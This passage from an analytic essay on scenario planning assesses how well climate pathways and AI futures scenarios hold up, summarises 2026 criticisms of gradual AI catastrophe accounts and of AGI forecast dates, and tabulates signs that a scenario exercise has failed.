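Keywan Riahi of IIASA coordinated the development of the pathways. In MacNamara (2025), *Scientists long ago envisioned the end of climate cooperation*, he said that in recent years the world had largely developed in line with the third pathway, "Regional Rivalry". As in that pathway, countries cooperate less than they did and economic growth has been disappointing. But population projections are well below the pathway's, and clean technology has done much better than in the pathway.

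Even a closer match would be weak evidence for the method. For example, two stories might cover only whether countries cooperate, whether the economy grows quickly and whether technology spreads quickly. If all three happen in one story and none happen in the other, one of the stories will always match what actually happens on at least two of the three. The climate framework has five stories with many more features, and people choose which features to compare after seeing the result. Riahi was also judging a framework he helped to build.

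The pathways deserve some credit for including a fragmented world at a time when planners could have left it out. To learn more, someone would have to decide in advance which features to check and what counts as a match, have outsiders do the scoring, and compare the pathways with a set written by other people using another method. It would be even more useful to know whether any government that planned for regional rivalry was better prepared when it came.

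Failures are easier to interpret. Riahi thinks cheap clean energy has made the old worst case for emissions unlikely even if climate policies collapse everywhere, so modellers know which assumption to change. The British AI scenarios failed in a similar way at the low end, where AI may already have passed a limit set for 2030.

### Two criticisms from 2026

In many AI scenarios, society just reacts to changes in the technology. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises two accounts of gradual catastrophe for this. In Kasirzadeh's account, lesser harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. In the one by Kulveit and colleagues, people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. Both include feedback between AI and society, but it all increases the danger, and no one mounts serious opposition.

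Jedlička argues that people respond to what they believe is coming as well as to what has happened. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Fear of AI could likewise produce movements for and against it before the feared systems exist. He uses "social singularity" to mean a social break caused by the expectation of a technological threshold, which could happen even if nobody reaches that threshold. Countries may also adopt AI at different speeds, and early choices may become hard to undo. For these reasons, a path can branch or reverse. For example, Austrian voters rejected the Zwentendorf reactor before it had produced any electricity.

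The criticism applies less to sets that already contain opposition. In Slow Burn, populist parties campaign against AI and some organisations decide not to use it. But in Take-Off, mass protests don't seem to change anything. That could happen, though the writers should explain why the protests fail.

A planner can't tell from a list of social mechanisms which will prevail. Fear can also speed up a technology, as fear of a German bomb sped up work on nuclear weapons in the 1940s. A scenario without opposition can still be useful if it shows what opposition would have to prevent, much as a scenario without new policies does for policy. Each time a group repeats the injection, it should ask who would try to stop, redirect or hurry the AI, and whether they could succeed.

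The other criticism concerns dates. In their review of artificial general intelligence (AGI) forecasts, Sarma and colleagues report that none have come due, so nobody can check whether events given a 30 percent chance happen about 30 percent of the time. Tests of AI ability often become too easy within two years. Influential models also lack independent checks, and different wording can move an estimate by ten to fifteen years even when the definition of AGI stays the same.

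Sarma and colleagues give more weight to the move towards earlier dates, because surveys, prediction markets and computing models all show it. These methods may be less independent than they look, since people who answer surveys or trade on markets can read the models. Forecasters can at least check their accuracy on nearer-term questions, such as the length of software tasks AI can complete, where the expert panel of spring 2026 predicted slower progress than occurred.

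The review itself shows how hard independence has become, because models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of its first draft. The researchers directed the work and checked and revised the draft.

Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AGI forecasts as military planners treat a possible war over Taiwan, which they prepare for without first agreeing on its probability. This is good advice for choosing which arrival dates to write scenarios for. But whether the labour ministry should retrain workers now depends on how likely an early arrival is, so the ministry still needs a rough probability and a date to review it.

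### Signs that an exercise has failed

Most failures leave traces that a reader can find in the finished document.

| Failure | Visible sign | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| The society is decoration | Pages on politics and trust, followed by the same effects of AI everywhere | Swap the societies of two scenarios and see whether the consequences have to change |
| All scenarios share one date | Capable AI always arrives in or near the end year | Move its arrival by five years and look for a consequence that changes |
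| Every high-capability world is alike | Better AI always brings fast adoption, lost jobs and rivalry | Look for capable AI that few people use, or that arrives among cooperating countries |
| Society only reacts | Nobody in any story slows AI down, speeds it up or redirects it | Find one event where people's actions change the capability path |
| Nothing could prove it wrong | No statement has both a date and a measure | Ask what the group would have to see next year to drop a scenario |
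| No decision is affected | A list of "implications" without options or thresholds | Compare the group's ranking of its options before and after |

The 2026 British scenario set passes the first check, because of Slow Burn and Open Frontier, but fails the second. It does better on the third than it would on adoption scores alone, because security scores range from 1 to 5 across the three worlds with more capable AI, and one of those worlds has close international cooperation.

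The last check needs care, because an exercise can be worthwhile even if the decision stays the same. The labour ministry might favour insurance before and after the exercise, but learn that payments more than four and a half months late would make retraining the safer choice. If a group can't name anything that would have changed its ranking, the scenarios probably played no part in the decision. Someone has to record the group's ranking before the first workshop, because people tend to remember afterwards that they held their final view all along.
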